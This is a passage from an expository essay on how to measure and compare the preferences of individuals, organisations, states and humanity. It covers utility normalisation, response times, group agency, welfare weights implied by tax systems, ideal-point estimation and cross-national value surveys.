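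Their second argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose we give Ana slightly more weight, knowing nothing about what others want. The chance that this tips a decision between two options is proportional to the gap between them on her scale, because a larger gap moves the total further. If the decision tips, she gains that same gap. Her expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared. Averaging the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. If we cared only about her chance of tipping the decision, we would equalise the average gap instead of the variance.

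Variance is the only rule that both arguments can support, so the paper tentatively prefers it. I give more weight to the second argument because it explains why the gaps should be squared, whereas in the first the squaring follows from a choice of geometry.

### Which options count

The variance of a person's utilities depends on which options are listed, so normalising by variance can give a different result when an option is added or removed. If doing nothing is removed from the valley's list, Ana's and Chloe's standard deviations are both 0.450, and the wetland wins by 2.45 to 2.22. The removal should make no difference, because nobody in the valley prefers doing nothing to the wetland.

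Adding a near-duplicate can also change the winner. Suppose the engineers offer a concrete dam and an earth dam, and each resident rates the two equally. Chloe now has two excellent options, so her utilities are more spread out and the rule stretches them less. The wetland now beats each dam by 2.36 to 2.18, so its supporters could win by proposing a second dam. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which reports joint work with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, notes that duplicates never affect the range rule. Armstrong calls this rule the "dumbest" but finds it has the best formal properties.

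Equalising variance therefore requires a measure over options, which is a set of weights for how much each option counts towards the spread. MacAskill and co-authors propose using the probabilities that the decision-maker would assign to facing each option before seeing any evidence, so that the scale doesn't shift as the decision-maker learns more. No one in the valley could write these probabilities down. A practical substitute is to have near-duplicates share the weight of a single option. This makes the dam win again, but somebody still has to judge which options are near-duplicates.

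The analyst must also decide whether to rescale afresh for each decision or keep one scale for all of them. Rescaling each time can produce a cycle. In this example, adapted from the paper's proof, 100 residents are choosing a site for a flood siren:

| Residents | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If only two sites are available, each resident has one better and one worse option, and every rule makes the gap between them the same for all residents, so the result is a simple majority vote. B beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40, which forms a cycle. If the analyst uses the table's scale for every decision, the totals are 90 for A, 100 for B and 110 for C, and there is no cycle.

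A fixed scale also lets one decision matter more to some people than to others. Rescaling each time gives Ana as much influence over the siren as a neighbour who would have to sleep beside it. But to use a fixed scale, the analyst must know where today's options fall among everything the residents might ever face. MacAskill and co-authors concede that people often won't know this. They say they are describing which decision is correct, and that finding a usable procedure is a separate task.

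### What a common scale claims

Someone who equalises the variance could be claiming that people's preferences are equally strong overall. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and the utilities provide no evidence for it. MacAskill and co-authors disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories truly compare.

A second possible claim is that even if Chloe does feel everything more intensely than Ana, it would be unfair to let her outvote Ana on every issue for that reason. Elections already give passionate and lukewarm voters one vote each. Evidence that Chloe's feelings are stronger would refute the claim about true strength but not the claim about fairness.

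The third view is only that people need some common scale to reach an agreement, even if there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. Anyone who takes this view should also consider bargaining rules that need no common unit.

For a public decision, fairness seems the most defensible of these, but if the analyst rescales for each decision, weak preferences can count as much as strong ones. Suppose Ben barely minds which flood scheme goes ahead, while Chloe's home is at stake. After rescaling, his preferences count as much as hers. If he were completely indifferent he would have no influence, yet the slightest preference gives him as much influence as anyone else.

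### Just-noticeable differences

To find out whose preferences really are stronger, the analyst needs evidence from outside the two utility functions. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a natural unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. He took it as a first principle that this unit is equal for everyone.

Ng explains the idea with sugar in coffee. Someone who likes two spoonfuls best may notice no difference between 2 and 1.95, or between 1.95 and 1.9, yet prefer 2 to 1.9. We could in principle count the noticeable steps between a person's worst and best options. If Ana's scale contained 20 steps and Chloe's 10, k would be 2 and the wetland would win easily. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that we can derive such a unit from consumers' choices alone.

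Ng derives the equality of the steps from the principle that society is better off if at least half the population becomes noticeably better off and nobody else becomes noticeably worse off. In the limiting case, where each step is just too small to notice, raising half the population by one step and lowering the other half by one leaves society exactly as well off as before. Suppose there are four residents, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. The first change raises Ana and Ben by one step and lowers Chloe and Dev by one. The second raises Ana and Dev by one and lowers Ben and Chloe by one. Ben and Dev are back where they started, Ana is up two steps and Chloe is down two. Since neither change made society better or worse, Ana's gain must count exactly as much as Chloe's loss.

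The derivation is valid, but a sceptic can reject the principle that a gain someone can only just notice outweighs a loss someone else can't quite notice. A person who doubts that everyone's steps are equal has no reason to accept it. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* questions whether the steps are equal even for one person and one sense. How could someone know that the difference between no weight and a noticeable weight equals the difference between that weight and a slightly heavier one?

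How finely people can tell options apart may also have little to do with how much they care about them. A trained taster can tell apart dozens of coffees that seem identical to someone else, but that doesn't show that the taster would suffer more from going without coffee.

### Willingness to pay

Money is a more familiar unit. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* measures the force of a motive by the sum that a person "will just give up" to satisfy it. Suppose Ana would pay up to $4,000 to have the wetland instead of the dam, and Chloe would pay up to $9,000 to have the dam instead of the wetland. Measured in dollars, Chloe's preference outweighs Ana's.

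But suppose Ana earns $20,000 a year and Chloe earns $300,000. Ana is then offering a fifth of her income and Chloe 3 per cent of hers. Greaves and Lederman point out that comparing people's gains and losses in dollars assumes an extra dollar does as much for a rich person as for a poor one, which they call highly implausible.

One correction is to assume that utility rises with the logarithm of income, so that losing the same share of income hurts everyone equally. Ana's offer then represents about seven times as much utility as Chloe's, which reverses the result in favour of the wetland. But this correction assumes the comparison between people that the analyst was trying to measure.

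People also differ in how much they care about money at a given income. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving a dollar the same value on every scale, then noted that this could produce absurd results for a theory that gives dollars no value. A monk might give up all their savings for a trivial improvement, and would count as having enormously strong preferences on this scale. The commenter proposed using a small share of everything a person owns instead of money alone.

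Comparisons between group averages may be more reliable than comparisons between two people. An early statistical method in *Economic essays* used household budgets to compare how much families wanted one more unit of something, such as housing. It combined hundreds of families because chance affects any one family's budget too much. A method like this might help a government compare rich and poor districts, but an analyst can't use it to compare two individuals, such as Ana and Chloe.

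### Response times

People often decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem close. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses these response times to estimate a population's average preference. The standard method, fitting a single reward to everyone's pooled choices, can misrepresent that average when people's preferences differ.

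They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. Imagine a marker that starts at zero and wanders randomly while someone compares the dam with the wetland. It also drifts towards the preferred option at a speed v, which stands for the difference in utility. The person chooses when the marker reaches a boundary at +b or −b, so a higher b means a more cautious person. The probability of choosing the preferred option is

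P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Choices reveal only the product of b and v, so Ben's choices alone couldn't show whether he cared more than Ana or was just less erratic. Response times can distinguish these two explanations. In this model the average decision takes (b/v) × tanh(bv) units of time, where tanh is a standard function that levels off at 1. If Ben has v = 1 and b = 1, he takes 0.76 units on average. If he has v = 0.5 and b = 2, he makes each choice just as often but takes 3.05 units, four times as long.

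Response times can also reverse a conclusion about which option a group favours. Suppose everyone has b = 1, 70 per cent of residents slightly prefer the wetland (v = 0.5) and 30 per cent strongly prefer the dam (v = 2). The wetland gets about 52 per cent of choices, but the average utility difference favours the dam, because 0.3 × 2 is more than 0.7 × 0.5. Choices understate strong preferences, since nobody can choose the dam more than 100 per cent of the time. But the dam's supporters would take about half as long to answer as the wetland's, so a method that uses response times can detect their stronger preference.

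Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that converts each choice and its response time into an estimate of v. Each estimate is very noisy, but the average of the estimates approaches the population average of v as the number of answers grows, even if each person answers only once. They estimate the boundary from how rare very fast answers are, since a higher boundary takes longer to reach. In simulations, the new method's error kept falling as they added choices, while the standard method's error levelled off.

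They also tested the new method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 later. The target was the average of the participants' trade-offs between money and delay, each estimated from that person's choices alone. On a similarity measure where 1 means a perfect match in direction, the new method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while the standard method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994.

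The improvement is small because the standard method was already close. More importantly for Ana and Chloe, the test couldn't show whether response times reveal who cares more. The researchers calculated the target from choices alone, which can't separate strong preferences from consistent ones, and they compared only the direction of the estimates, not their size.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If boundaries differ, the procedure settles on the lowest one in the population, and the estimate of the average preference can be wrong. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each identifiable group, such as people using the same interface. The model also assumes the same amount of random noise for everyone. Response times can't establish a common unit without these assumptions.

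People can also choose quickly when little is at stake. Almost anyone would take $10 over $5 immediately, yet might spend weeks deciding whether to move house. Response times are most useful for comparing people who face the same short, familiar question. Before comparing Ana's and Chloe's response times on the dam, the analyst could time both on questions they should care about equally, such as choices between small sums of money if their incomes are similar. If Chloe is slower on those too, her slowness about the dam is poor evidence that she cares less.

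## Finding what organisations and states pursue

The analyst now has ways to measure what Ana, Ben and Chloe value, but can't interview the water company itself. A director could answer for it, but might give their own views or the official line. Before measuring what the company pursues, the analyst has to find out whether it has a target of its own.

### Group agents and the discursive dilemma

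The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. They define an agent as anything that forms beliefs and goals, keeps them fairly consistent and in line with the evidence, and acts on them. This definition doesn't require a group consciousness, so a company could qualify even though it consists only of people following rules.

Their argument begins with a voting problem. Suppose the company has three directors, who agree that it should build the dam if and only if a flood is likely and the dam would work.

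| | A flood is likely | A dam would work | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for building, and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma.

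The company can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the reasons and deriving the decision from the results, in which case it builds, or by voting only on whether to build, in which case it doesn't. Because the decision depends on which method the company uses, an analyst who knows only the directors' opinions can't predict it.

A group can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. In one of Pettit's examples, three worker-owners consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition gets two votes out of three, so voting on the conditions commits the group to the sacrifice.

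List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that when questions are logically connected, no voting procedure can do all of the following: work whatever consistent opinions the members hold, always give the group a complete and consistent set of opinions, count all members equally, and settle each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

Requiring a larger majority restores consistency. If more than two thirds of members must accept each of three statements, then fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. If that member is consistent, the three statements can't contradict one another. But with three directors, "more than two thirds" means all of them, and this company would have no opinion about floods, dams or building.

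Groups also face the dilemma over time. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority may want to spend more on other things too, even if every member has a consistent budget in mind. A party that often contradicted itself like this would be ridiculed, so Pettit expects groups with a purpose to let past decisions settle many later ones. They may then hold positions that most of their current members reject.

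Individualists reply that we can explain all this by looking at the members. Suppose the company votes only on the reasons, and Director 2 cares most about stopping the dam. Director 2 can vote that a flood is unlikely, which gives that view a majority, and the company doesn't build. If the company votes only on whether to build, Directors 2 and 3 may care more about getting the company to accept the reasons they believe in, and vote to build. Either way, the outcome depends on what the directors care about most, not on the procedure. Tactical voting can also give the company a "belief" that nobody holds. Even if all three directors expected a flood, two of them could deny it to block the dam.

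This reply is convincing when directors can predict each other's votes and are willing to misreport their opinions. It is weaker for decisions spread over years, because directors can't vote tactically on questions they don't foresee. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and finds no gap between the attitudes of groups and their members. It concludes that the dilemma is a lesson about designing institutions and doesn't show that groups have minds.

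### Does treating the group as one agent predict anything?

An analyst can leave the question about minds open and ask whether treating the company as one agent predicts its behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* counts a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one goal-directed agent in place of the members, still predicts what the group does after someone changes the members' preferences. The agent's behaviour must also depend on its circumstances. Otherwise a model in which the group is indifferent to everything would fit any behaviour, as it did for Ana's flood insurance.

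The paper tests the idea on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. Each country sets its pollution level by some voting rule, taking the other countries' levels into account. The single-agent model gives each country a utility function of the same form as a citizen's:

U = A·q − B·q² − D·Q²,

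where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D describe the country's preferences. The researchers then changed how much citizens wanted to pollute, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels.

When each country adopted the median citizen's choice, the single-agent model's error was 89 per cent smaller than the error from assuming that nothing had changed. Under a more elaborate rule that charges voters for the losses their votes impose on others, it was 95 per cent smaller. But when each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the model did 9 per cent worse than assuming no change. The researchers kept the simulation simple and present it as a proof of concept, but it suggests that the decision procedure affects whether a group has a target of its own.

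### One description for members and groups

In the simulation, citizens and countries have the same kind of utility function. In 2024, Kulveit called for a theory in which this holds at every level. One reason to want such a theory is that groups and their members influence each other. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit helps lead, points out that social choice theory describes how individual preferences combine into a collective one, but not how the collective changes the individuals. For example, a movement can turn its followers into cultists. If the water company's advertising makes Ana like the dam, a survey of Ana partly measures the company's influence.

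The research group calls the theory it wants "vertical game theory", because ordinary game theory mostly describes agents on the same level. Kulveit adds that the theory should allow a company to have different beliefs from its employees and goals that concern them, such as making them more loyal. It should also express what it would mean for a group to be kind to its members. Kulveit has not yet supplied the mathematics to meet these requirements.

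*Coalitional agency*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, treats people, companies and countries as coalitions whose parts make and keep bargains. The United States, for instance, began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since. In 2025 Ngo suggested that members of a coalition would bargain over how to make decisions, partly because maximising a weighted sum of their utilities could give everything to one of them. They would favour procedures that give nobody a reason to lie. Prediction markets could set the coalition's beliefs, auctions could decide whose plan to follow, and votes could set its goals.

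Ngo conjectures that rational members would often arrive at something like this, but calls the work vague and tentative. It also remains unclear why members would keep a bargain that later turned out badly for them.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, work out a small part of such a theory. They represent every agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. A group is the same type of object, as Kulveit wants. To find the group's probability for an outcome, we raise each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two departments of the water company have equal weights:

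| | Repair pipes | Build a dam | Build new offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Sales | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Company | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In this model, an agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Engineering's average utility is −0.54 if it acts alone and −0.51 if it joins the company, and the same is true of sales. Each department loses much of its chance of getting its second favourite outcome, but the repairs they both want most become more likely.

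Lee and colleagues prove that every member can gain in this way only if there are at least three possible outcomes. If the group instead averages its members' probabilities, which amounts to letting a random member decide, they can never all gain. The theory was designed for neural networks, and its utilities come from the way developers train them. No one has shown that it describes the goals of a company or a ministry.

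### Reading a government's weights from its taxes

Economists already have a working method for states, called inverse-optimum analysis. It assumes that a government has set taxes and benefits as well as it can by its own standards. If so, the last euro it gives to any income group must be worth exactly what it costs. If it were worth more, the government would give more. An economist can therefore calculate the cost and treat it as the value:

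weight on an income group = 1 + revenue lost through changes in behaviour, per euro given.

Suppose a small tax cut gives €100,000 to poor households. Some people who earn slightly more respond by working fewer hours to qualify, which costs the treasury another €100,000 in lost tax and extra benefits. Each euro given has cost the treasury €2, so the weight is 2. If the tax cut had instead drawn people into jobs and brought in €30,000, the weight would have been 0.7.

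In *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, Isaak and Jessen (2023) applied this to the German tax and benefit system of 2017. Using data on 12,911 households, they estimated how people trade income against free time, then simulated giving each income percentile in turn an extra €100 a year. The welfare weight was about 2.9 for the poorest percentile, 2.0 around the 10th and just below 1 at the 20th. Above that it changed much less, rising slightly between the 25th and 35th percentiles.

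The weights implicit in a tax system do not necessarily show what the state cares about. *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy* (Isaak and Jessen, 2026) finds that the German system places about twice as much weight on a euro for someone at the 10th percentile as on a euro for someone at the 20th. It also finds markedly higher weights for couples with low to middle incomes than for singles. This is because tax cuts at those incomes lead some people in better-off couples, especially second earners, to work less. The cuts therefore cost more, and under the paper's method a higher cost implies that the state values the recipients' income more. Couples would get the same high weight even if policymakers had never considered this effect.

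A government's weights therefore depend on what it believes about people's behaviour, just as the value of Ana's furniture depended on how likely she thought a flood was. *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden* (Bastani and Lundberg, 2017) examines Swedish taxes from 1971 to 2012. Under the paper's main assumption about how strongly earnings respond to tax, the top tenth of earners always had a negative weight, and it was especially negative in the 1970s and 1980s. A negative weight means that the state was giving up revenue to make these people poorer, since lower taxes on them would have brought in more.

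Swedish politicians may have wanted to hold down top incomes as an end in itself, or they may have thought that high earners would keep working despite the tax. If earnings respond less to tax than Bastani and Lundberg mainly assumed, the weights on top earners become positive in the later years. But Bastani and Lundberg found government reports suggesting that politicians believed something close to their main assumption, which makes it less likely that politicians simply misjudged the response.

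### Values or bargaining?

Even a well-informed government may choose taxes to win votes. Before Dutch elections, the main parties send detailed tax plans to CPB, an economic forecasting bureau, which publishes estimates of their effects. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) uses the 2002 plans to calculate how much weight four parties, ranging from socialists to free-market conservatives, gave to people at different incomes. The left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties. But the differences were small, and all four parties stayed close to the weights implied by the existing tax system.

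All four parties, including the socialists, also gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor. That is easier to explain by the number of middle-income voters than by socialist values. Jacobs and colleagues call the numbers "political weights" because they also reflect attempts to win votes and influence coalition talks after an election.

Taxes may also be a poor guide to citizens' values. *Revealed Preference for Redistribution and the Role of Government* (Rodemeier and Sun, 2026) reports experiments in which Americans made choices with real stakes about transfers to the poor and the rich. People across the political spectrum showed strong concern for the poor, and their choices implied far more progressive taxes than existing political agendas do. Rodemeier and Sun attribute this gap to dislike of redistribution by government. Liberals worry that the government will misuse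 the money, while conservatives object to taxation as coercion.

*The Welfare of Nations* (Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues, 2025) builds politics into the model by treating the state's objective as a combination of citizens' views about whose welfare should count, weighted by each group's political power. This is more realistic than leaving politics out, but the resulting objective reflects the balance of power as well as citizens' values.

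The weights also depend on what the economist assumes a government could care about. Rostam-Afschar, Jessen and Metzing, in *Optimal Taxation When the Tax Burden Matters*, find that the German tax system conflicts with the aims of a planner who cares only about people's welfare and its distribution, but fits those of a planner who also dislikes high tax bills.

The German weights are best described as the price Germany currently pays to redistribute. To show that they are also a target, we would need to see the government restore them after a change in circumstances. Suppose a change in the labour market raised the cost of giving the poorest another euro from €2.90 to €4. A government that valued that euro at €2.90 would cut the help until the cost of the last euro fell back to €2.90. A government that mainly wanted to avoid upsetting voters would leave taxes unchanged, and its implied weight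 would rise to 4. In Sweden, the weight on people without work rose sharply in the 1970s, fell drastically around 1990 and then rose again, so it was not a fixed target over those four decades.

### Placing voters and states on one scale

Taxes reveal little about a state's views on disarmament or human rights, but its votes can. Political scientists use ideal-point estimation to place voters, legislators or states on a common scale. The method assumes that each voter has a favourite position x, called an ideal point, and that each proposal offers a choice between two outcomes, one if it passes (y) and one if it fails (n). If a voter's loss grows with the square of the distance from x, the advantage of voting yes is

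(x − n)² − (x − y)² = 2(y − n)(x − m),

where m is the midpoint between the two outcomes. Votes also depend on things the model leaves out, so it adds random noise and predicts a probability:

P(yes) = Φ( β(x − m) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the trade-off study, and β measures how sharply the proposal divides people on either side of m. If m is 0 and β is 1, a legislator at 1 votes yes 84 per cent of the time and one at −1 does so 16 per cent. A computer searches for the ideal points, midpoints and βs that make the actual votes most probable.

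As with utilities, the zero and the unit of a scale are arbitrary. If members of parliament vote on ten bills and valley residents answer ten unrelated questions, each group gets its own scale, and we can't compare a score of 1 on one with a score of 1 on the other. Questions that both groups answer can link the scales. Suppose two shared questions have midpoints at 0 and 2 on the parliamentary scale, and at −1 and 0 on the residents' scale. We can convert any parliamentary score to the residents' scale by halving it and subtracting 1, so a member at 3 on the parliamentary scale is at 0.5 on the residents'.

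Comparing different years raises the same problem. Researchers used to measure how close two states were by how often they voted the same way in the United Nations General Assembly. But if the Assembly holds more votes on an issue that divides two states, they will seem to drift apart even if neither has changed its position. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) addresses this by using resolutions that the Assembly votes on repeatedly, which link one year's scale to the next. It treats abstaining as a position between yes and no, and estimates an ideal point for each state in each year from 1946 to 2012.

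Their single dimension reflects how far a state supports or opposes the international order led by the United States, so it can't show every important difference between states. General Assembly resolutions are also mostly non-binding, so a government can vote for one without giving anything up. Its ideal point is therefore better evidence of the side it takes in public than of what it would sacrifice.

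Shared questions link two groups only if answers relate to underlying views in the same way in both. A resident may answer a question about the dam by thinking about floods, while a member of parliament may vote as the party instructs. The question's midpoint could then be 0 for residents and 1 for politicians, even if their underlying views were the same. An analyst who assumed the same midpoint for both groups would misplace every resident relative to the politicians, and might wrongly conclude that parliament's views differed from those of residents.

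*When Does Joint Scaling Allow for Direct Comparisons of Preferences?* (Lewis and Tausanovitch, 2013) tested the assumption that shared questions relate to ideology in the same way for voters and politicians. It used American data of the kind researchers had used to place both groups on one scale, and found that the assumption did not hold. An analyst may still be able to say which of two voters is further to the left, because comparisons within each group can remain valid. It is much harder to say whether a voter is to the left of a senator.

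### Mission statements, incentives and conduct

The water company casts no public votes and sets no taxes, so the analyst needs other evidence. Suppose the company promises in its mission statement to "protect the valley", pays its managers a bonus for every litre sold, and keeps the reservoir full through the autumn, which leaves no room for floodwater.

The company's mission statement is weak evidence of what it pursues, because the company can easily publish one without following it. The statement becomes better evidence if outsiders can hold the company to it. Pettit's political party had to honour its old promises or lose its followers' respect, and a company that could lose its licence for breaking its promises has a similar reason to keep them. The analyst could look for occasions when the directors turned down a profitable plan because it conflicted with the statement.

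The bonus shows what the company rewards, which is a good clue to what managers will do. But the directors may have copied the scheme from another firm without thinking about floods, or managers may ignore it because the sums are small.

Conduct is the best evidence of the three, and an analyst can estimate a weight from it, much as economists do with taxes. Suppose that leaving space in the reservoir would cost the company $50,000 in lost sales and prevent an average of $500,000 in flood damage. If the company knows this and keeps the reservoir full, it gives a dollar of residents' losses less than a tenth of the weight it gives a dollar of its own. If it leaves space in a wetter year, when the same $50,000 would prevent $2 million in damage, the weight is at least a fortieth. This assumes the directors believe the flood forecasts and are legally free to lower the water level.

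If a regulator bans the bonus, the analyst could watch what happens next to find out whether the company is pursuing sales or just responding to the bonus. If managers start leaving room for floodwater, the bonus was probably driving their behaviour. If they keep the reservoir full and the directors find another way to reward sales, higher sales are probably the company's own target.

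## Representing humanity as a whole

An analyst can learn what a water company pursues by watching how it responds when a regulator bans its bonuses. Nobody regulates humanity from outside, so the analyst needs other evidence. International surveys help to show what people worldwide value, but they show much less about where markets, states and technologies are taking the world.

### From survey answers to a map

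The World Values Survey has asked national samples about religion, family, politics and work since 1981. Its eighth wave began in January 2024, and the World Values Survey (2025) planned to cover more than 80 countries. The European Values Study, a sister project, is also collecting data, but some countries will not start until 2027, according to its *Survey 2026* (2025). The newest complete wave is therefore the seventh. Together with its European counterpart, it covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022, according to the European Values Study.

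The best-known summary of these data is a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It is based on ten questions, which are listed in *Inglehart's values*.

| Answers that move a country from traditional to secular-rational | Answers that move a country from survival to self-expression |
|---|---|
| God is not important in my life | I am happy |
| Abortion can be justified | Homosexuality can be justified |
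| I am not very proud of my nationality | Most people can be trusted |
| More respect for authority would be bad | I have signed a petition |
| Children should learn independence and determination, not obedience and faith | The country should put free speech and people's say in government before order and stable prices |

Factor analysis turns the answers into positions by looking for a few dimensions that account for how answers vary together. If countries where God matters less also tend to accept abortion, one dimension can summarise both answers. *World Value Survey Data* explains that each country's position comes from its factor scores on the ten questions, after the axes are rotated to tie each question as closely as possible to a single axis.

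The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) interprets the first dimension as the importance of religious doctrine and the second as people's independence from family obligations in planning their lives. It adds that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. A wider set of 40 questions provides some support for this, with two dimensions capturing about 81 per cent of the variation between countries. But factor analysis finds only differences, so if people everywhere cared equally about their children's health, that value would not appear on the map, however much it mattered to them.

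Several of the ten answers are also not values in the sense used here. Happiness is closer to welfare, trust is a belief about other people, and signing a petition is something a person did. A country could move towards self-expression because its people became happier, even if their values stayed the same.

### What country averages hide

Suppose everyone in one country rates the justifiability of divorce at 5 out of 10, while half the people in another country rate it 1 and half rate it 9. Both countries average 5. To show such differences, *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* (Euste, Arjonillo and Saloma, 2026) pairs each map of countries with maps that plot individual respondents around their country's average.

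The problem is worst near the middle of the map, because countries whose citizens disagree more tend to have averages closer to the rest of the world's. An analyst who assumed that a central position meant moderate citizens could be badly wrong about South Africa or India, for example.

Averaging countries also differs from averaging people. If 10 million people in one country average 8 on a question and 90 million in another average 2, the average country scores 5 but the average person scores 2.6. The map gives Iceland and China one point each. That is sensible for comparing cultures, but a description of what humanity values needs to weight countries by population.

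### Does a question measure the same thing everywhere?

Comparing countries also requires measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each of them. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the standard model:

answer = starting point + slope × attitude + error.

Take the question about divorce, and suppose it is meant to reveal support for personal choice. Here are the average answers in four invented countries from people with the same two levels of support:

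| Country | Starting point | Slope | Answer if support is 2 | Answer if support is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

**Configural invariance** requires the question to reflect the same attitude in every country. It fails in D, where people give the same answer regardless of how much they support personal choice. Configural invariance alone doesn't permit any comparison of scores.

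**Metric invariance** also requires equal slopes. Suppose young people's support is two points higher than old people's in both A and B. Their answers differ by two points in A but by only one in B, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that age matters less in B. A and C have the same slope, so the analyst can compare the effect of age between them.

**Scalar invariance** requires equal starting points as well. People in C answer one point higher than people in A who have the same attitude, perhaps because divorce in C rarely leaves anyone poor. C's average would therefore be higher even if people in both countries supported personal choice equally. Analysts need scalar invariance to compare averages, as they do when they place countries on a map.

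Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they cannot test this with one question. They ask several questions about the same attitude and check whether a single set of slopes and starting points fits all the countries nearly as well as a separate set for each.

### The dispute over country scores

The value scores behind the map have done badly in such tests. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, quotes an earlier study by Alemán and Woods, which concluded that the survey's value scores are mostly not comparable between countries, except among a few rich Western ones. Alemán and Woods covered only four of the ten cultural zones Welzel divides the world into, and tested only one country in each of three of those zones.

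Sokolov tested Welzel's newer index of emancipative values, which developed from the self-expression dimension, in all ten zones. Its twelve questions cover personal autonomy, sexual and reproductive choice, gender equality, and people's say in public life. The index failed at the configural level because, in every zone, at least one question had a weak, undetectable or reversed relation to the value it was supposed to measure. The three questions about divorce, abortion and homosexuality were an exception. Using a method that allows small differences in slopes and starting points, Sokolov found that these "choice" scores were comparable across all the countries in the survey.

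In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart reject the standard itself. They argue that a country-level score should be judged by how well it predicts other things, and that answers to a set of questions can correlate across countries even if they don't correlate among individuals. On their view, the index resembles a price index, which usefully combines the prices of rent and bread whether or not they rise together. They also argue that averaging thousands of answers removes individual errors, which makes relationships between variables clearer across countries than across individuals.

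*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) also argues, on arithmetical grounds, that a question can fail a statistical test comparing patterns of answers across countries without having a different meaning in any of them. If almost everyone in one country rates divorce 10 out of 10, their answers can hardly vary, so they can't rise and fall with answers to other questions. The test may then find a different pattern there, even if people understand the question exactly as people elsewhere do.

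Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that statistical methods for ordered answers can handle clustering at the end of a scale. They also argue that using predictions to validate the scores is circular, because relating countries' scores to anything else assumes that the scores are comparable. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, maintain the arithmetical objection and point to the index's explanatory power.

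Meuleman and colleagues have the stronger argument when the purpose is to place countries in a value space. Suppose people in rich countries have learned to give interviewers tolerant-sounding answers. Their countries would score higher, and since rich countries are also more often democratic, the scores would predict democracy even if tolerance had nothing to do with it. Averaging would not help, because it removes only errors that differ from person to person, not one that a whole country shares. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* makes a similar point using simulations and the choice scores themselves, so even the choice scores need checks beyond a test of invariance.

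Someone who only wants to forecast which countries will become more democratic can still use the index if its forecasts are accurate. Accurate forecasts would not show that Swedes value autonomy more than Ghanaians do, or by how much.

### Are values converging?

The survey suggests that countries' values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, although many twentieth-century theorists expected trade, media and rising incomes to make values more alike. Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions that appeared in all seven waves. The data cover 406,185 respondents from 76 countries that each took part in at least two waves.

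The simplest measure of how far countries differ is the standard deviation of their averages. From the first wave to the last, it rose by 141 per cent for the justifiability of homosexuality, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of teaching children obedience. Between the survey that first covered each country and the latest figures, the share of people who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

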